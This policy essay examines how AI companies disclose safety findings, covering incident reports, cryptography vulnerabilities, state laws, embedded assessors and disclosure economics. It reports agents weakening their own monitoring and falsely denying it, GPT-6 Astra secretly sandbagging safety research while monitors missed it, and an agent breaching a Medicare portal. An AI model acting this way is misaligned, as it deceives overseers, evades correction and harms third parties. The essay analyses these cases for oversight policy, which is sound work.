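OpenAI has published many findings that make it look bad. By 16 October 2026, it had described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). On 20 October, it described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company thought the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but had no satisfying explanation.

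In November 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Its staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when helping with some safety research. To measure this, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks, described as either safety or capabilities research. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was described as capabilities research and about 10% when it was described as safety research, without disclosing that it was holding back. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had essentially no gap.

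The gap was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and it grew during reinforcement learning. OpenAI says that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. But OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company did not find the exact cause.

Competitors can use this partial result immediately. Any company that relies on AI for safety research can run the same comparison on its own model, and outside researchers can look for the cause. To disclose the result, OpenAI had to admit to customers that its model sometimes secretly does poor work and that its monitoring can miss it.

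In its August report, Anthropic also admits mistakes. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists among them a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, and a production training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour.

A company may have good commercial reasons to disclose safety incidents. Staff or outside evaluators might reveal an incident anyway, and a company that speaks first can explain what happened. Disclosure may also attract safety researchers and make the company's reassurances more believable. But these reasons are strongest for incidents that many people already know about. Because companies choose what to publish, 19 published cases could be nearly all of the incidents or a small fraction of them.

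Publication also often comes months after an incident. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

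Commercial secrecy is a poor excuse for the Medicare delay, because OpenAI could have told the portal's operator that an agent had broken in without revealing anything about how it trains its models. The operator needed to know quickly so it could check the records and close the gap, whereas other AI developers could have waited for a fuller account. If OpenAI's staff knew of the breach in June, the company withheld a finding from the people it most concerned, but if they discovered it only later, the delay was a failure of monitoring.

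### Weaknesses in cryptography

Full and immediate publication can be the wrong choice when a finding would help attackers. Software researchers usually tell the maker of a faulty program first and publish after a fixed period. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual period as 90 days, sometimes with another 30. The deadline gives the maker time to write a patch and a reason not to put it off.

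This compromise works if attackers don't already know about the fault, can't find it before the maker patches it, and can't quickly work it out from the patch. AI makes all three conditions less likely to hold. Landolt and colleagues report that the time needed to turn a patch into an attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours.

The next table shows how likely an attacker is to find a weakness independently before defenders have fixed it.

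| Attacker's chance of finding it each month | If the fix takes 3 months | If the fix takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 38% |
| 10% | 27% | 92% |

A browser maker can often patch a fault within weeks, but replacing an encryption method can take years because banks, phones and government systems all have to change. A flaw in the method is therefore less likely to stay secret until the fix is complete, but publishing a working attack at the start would leave everyone exposed for longer.

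In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in cryptography and told the US government. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) summarises the story.

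The companies responded on 5 December with *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), which announced no pause. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, arguing in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. The table supports this argument. If other groups with similar models have a 10% chance of finding a weakness each month, a pause at two companies mostly delays the people who would design a replacement.

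The case for limited disclosure is that the companies could tell the people who maintain encryption standards which methods to stop using and keep the details of the attack from everyone else. But if the companies tell only a government, it may want the weakness to stay open. The National Security Agency, for example, breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. A confidential report also sets no publication deadline, so there is less pressure to fix the weakness.

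Even the joint statement revealed that such weaknesses exist and that AI can find them, which makes searching for them look more worthwhile to anyone with a capable model. This is a reason to have defenders ready before an announcement, though in this case the press had already reported the story.

Companies can also give defenders a head start by controlling who gets a new AI system. In Landolt and colleagues' model, releasing a system to defenders first helps them, but releasing it to everyone at once doesn't, because defenders have to test and distribute a patch while an attacker needs only one working attack. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview while the public could not use it. Landolt and colleagues' estimate of the size of the benefit is uncertain, because they got their estimates of AI capabilities from a panel of language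 models.

### Incident reports, fines and audits

Laws can discourage developers from withholding safety findings. Three US states have passed frontier AI laws that require some disclosure. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares the three laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audits under the Illinois law.

| Law | What large developers must do | Timing | Does it cover early, uncertain findings? |
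|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026; reports within 15 days | Rarely |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents | From January 2027; reports within 72 hours | Rarely |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Have an independent audit every year | Audits from 2028 | Possibly, if auditors examine internal test records |

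Under SB 53, a critical safety incident, which a company must report, usually involves death, injury or the kind of catastrophe the law aims to prevent. The definition also covers a model that deceives the company to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and indicates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That might include the agent that weakened OpenAI's monitoring and denied doing so. It probably would not include the gap in GPT-6 Astra's safety work, since OpenAI measured the gap in tests and did not link it to a particular danger.

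The Medicare breach would probably not have qualified either, because its direct effects were minor. Even if it had, the company would have reported it to California's Office of Emergency Services rather than the Australian government. A duty to tell the victim would have been more useful in that case.

Fines under these laws are small. SB 53 allows up to $1 million for each violation, and the RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation. The RAISE Act applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

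Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $20 million in lost sales. If the company hides the incident and is found out, it loses that $20 million plus $50 million more because customers and courts trust it less. Without a fine, hiding the incident has a lower expected cost than reporting it if the chance of discovery is below 28.6%. A $1 million fine for hiding it lowers that threshold only to 28.2%, so the fine hardly matters. Raising the chance of discovery from 20% to 40%, however, would make reporting the less costly choice.

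Whistleblower protection could encourage employees to report safety findings. SB 53 forbids companies to punish certain safety staff for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a substantial danger. This can cover an uncertain finding, because the employee doesn't need proof that harm has occurred. But the employee has to recognise the danger, and may worry about finding another job in a small industry.

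Legally required reports can also reveal little. US rules require makers of autonomous vehicles to report collisions, but Sandhaus and colleagues note that the forms rarely contain enough detail to improve a vehicle's design, and companies share little beyond the minimum. An AI incident report that gave only the date and the model's name would also have too little detail. To help other developers, it would need to describe what the model did, what instructions it had and which safeguards failed.

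Audits may uncover earlier findings that a company did not publish. An auditor who sees that a company ran 40 safety tests and published 35 can ask about the other five. But if audits are annual, a finding from January could be out of date by the time anyone asks about it.

### Assessors inside the companies

An embedded assessor can learn of a problem while staff are still investigating it. Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, October 2026). It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

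OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works on an agreed range of questions and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

METR's experience suggests that redactions matter most when a safety finding also reveals capabilities. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies redacted little that was important to the conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying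 that the confidential details could help its competitors move faster.

Readers at least know that something is missing. METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its conclusions depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Like the sealed deposits of earlier centuries, this disclosure establishes that evidence exists without letting competitors use it. But a sealed deposit lets anyone check the claim later, whereas here readers have to trust METR's judgement. METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

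The arrangement has already made one early, uncertain finding public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. A law that requires companies to report incidents would not have required them to report this finding, because no accident had happened.

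Assessors depend on AI companies for access, and a company that dislikes a report can decline to renew the agreement that grants it. A legal right of access would protect assessors better.

### Confidential channels between companies

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, lets its members share findings without publishing them. They agreed in 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Members could use this arrangement to share rough results they wouldn't want to defend in public, such as an early sign that a common training method makes models deceptive. But the full agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell what members must report, how quickly, or what happens if they don't.

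The Forum's members are also competitors, so a company that fears pursuit would be reluctant to send them evidence that its model has a new ability. *Coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) proposes a coordinator that would receive evidence of dangerous abilities from developers and others, then pass important reports to defenders. This could cover findings made long before an incident. If nothing leaked, it would also keep competitors from reacting, which in Ding's model makes a warning much less dangerous.

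Companies could keep some findings private. The autonomous-vehicle engineers were more interested in "untrusted collaborations", in which several companies improve a common model without showing one another their data. Sandhaus and colleagues also suggest standard simulated tests. AI companies could similarly agree on a test for deception, run it privately and report only the scores. The scores would show which models have the problem, but the company that discovered it would still have to contribute the test.

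Several interviewees preferred to share data with universities because this would improve their company's reputation without directly giving competitors much. A university could similarly combine safety findings from several AI companies, but it would have to insist on publishing something useful, or the findings would stay confidential there too.

### Duties to report and the incentive to test

A company can avoid a duty to report bad results by not looking for them. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) analyses companies that can pay to learn how risky their products are. If a company already has the information, customers are better off when the law makes it disclose. But companies test more when they can withhold bad results, so voluntary disclosure can be the better rule overall.

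Suppose a safety test costs $1 million and has an 80% chance of a good result, which would add $3 million in profit if published. A bad result would cost the company $15 million if it became public and nothing if it stayed secret.

| Rule | Expected gain from testing | Does the company test? |
|---|---|---|
| It may keep a bad result secret | $1.4 million | Yes |
| It must publish every result | −$1.6 million | No |
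| It must report bad results, but confidentially, at a cost of $5 million each | $0.4 million | Yes |

Under compulsory publication, the company doesn't test, so nobody learns anything. The confidential reporting duty works better here than either alternative because the company tests and a regulator learns of the danger.

The example assumes that customers can't tell whether the company has tested. If they could, they would treat silence as bad news, and the right to keep quiet would be worth much less. In *Mandatory vs. voluntary disclosure of product risk information*, Ding, Friehe and Schulte (2026) study how compulsory and voluntary disclosure affect testing, considering observability, liability and the correlation between product risks.

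Companies also test for their own benefit. If finding a dangerous fault would save the company in the example $20 million, testing would be worth another $4 million on average, and the company would test even if it had to publish everything. Frontier companies are often in this position, since customers won't keep paying for agents that delete files or lie about their work. A duty to publish is more likely to discourage tests for rare catastrophes, which few customers ask about and which would mostly harm other people.

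Strict liability, under which a company pays for all the harm its product causes even if it was careful, can reduce the conflict. Polinsky and Shavell find that compulsory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect under this rule. Customers who expect full compensation don't mind a risky product, so the company has no reason to hide the risk. Under negligence, where the company pays only if it was careless, the conflict remains. Strict liability would work poorly for the worst AI accidents, because the harm could exceed everything the company owns.

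Higher penalties for silence don't always produce more disclosure. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) discusses a model by Dye (2017) in which a seller may hide bad news about an asset and later has to compensate the buyer. Larger damages can make the seller disclose less, because buyers who expect compensation worry less about silence and pay more for an asset whose seller says nothing. Schantl and Wagenhofer (2024) find that this no longer happens if silence harms the seller's reputation enough.

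The perverse effect should not apply to fines under the RAISE Act, because the money goes to the state rather than to customers. It could apply to shareholder lawsuits, because shareholders might be less wary of a company's silence if they expected to recover their losses.

The best disclosure rule may depend on what the company already knows. *Optimal Disclosure Mandate in Supply Chains* (Wong, Yang and Zhukov, 2024) studies companies that can look for conclusive evidence about the harm their suppliers cause. If a company doesn't know whether there is harm, the public learns most when the company can investigate privately and choose whether to disclose. If it already knows, visible investigations and compulsory disclosure work better.

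In AI, this would mean requiring reports of incidents like the Medicare breach and giving more protection to early research into whether a model might deceive people. The comparison is imperfect because AI safety evidence is rarely conclusive, and a company can claim that it is still checking for as long as it likes. Regulators could limit this by requiring certain tests before a model's release, so that a company can't avoid bad results by not testing, and by setting a deadline for a confidential report even if the cause is still unknown.

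No published study seems to have measured whether SB 53 has changed how much companies test their models. Counting public reports would not answer this, because fewer reports could mean safer models, less testing or more withheld findings. Ding suggests that companies give an oversight body or outside evaluator confidential records of all their evaluations, which could then be compared with what they publish.
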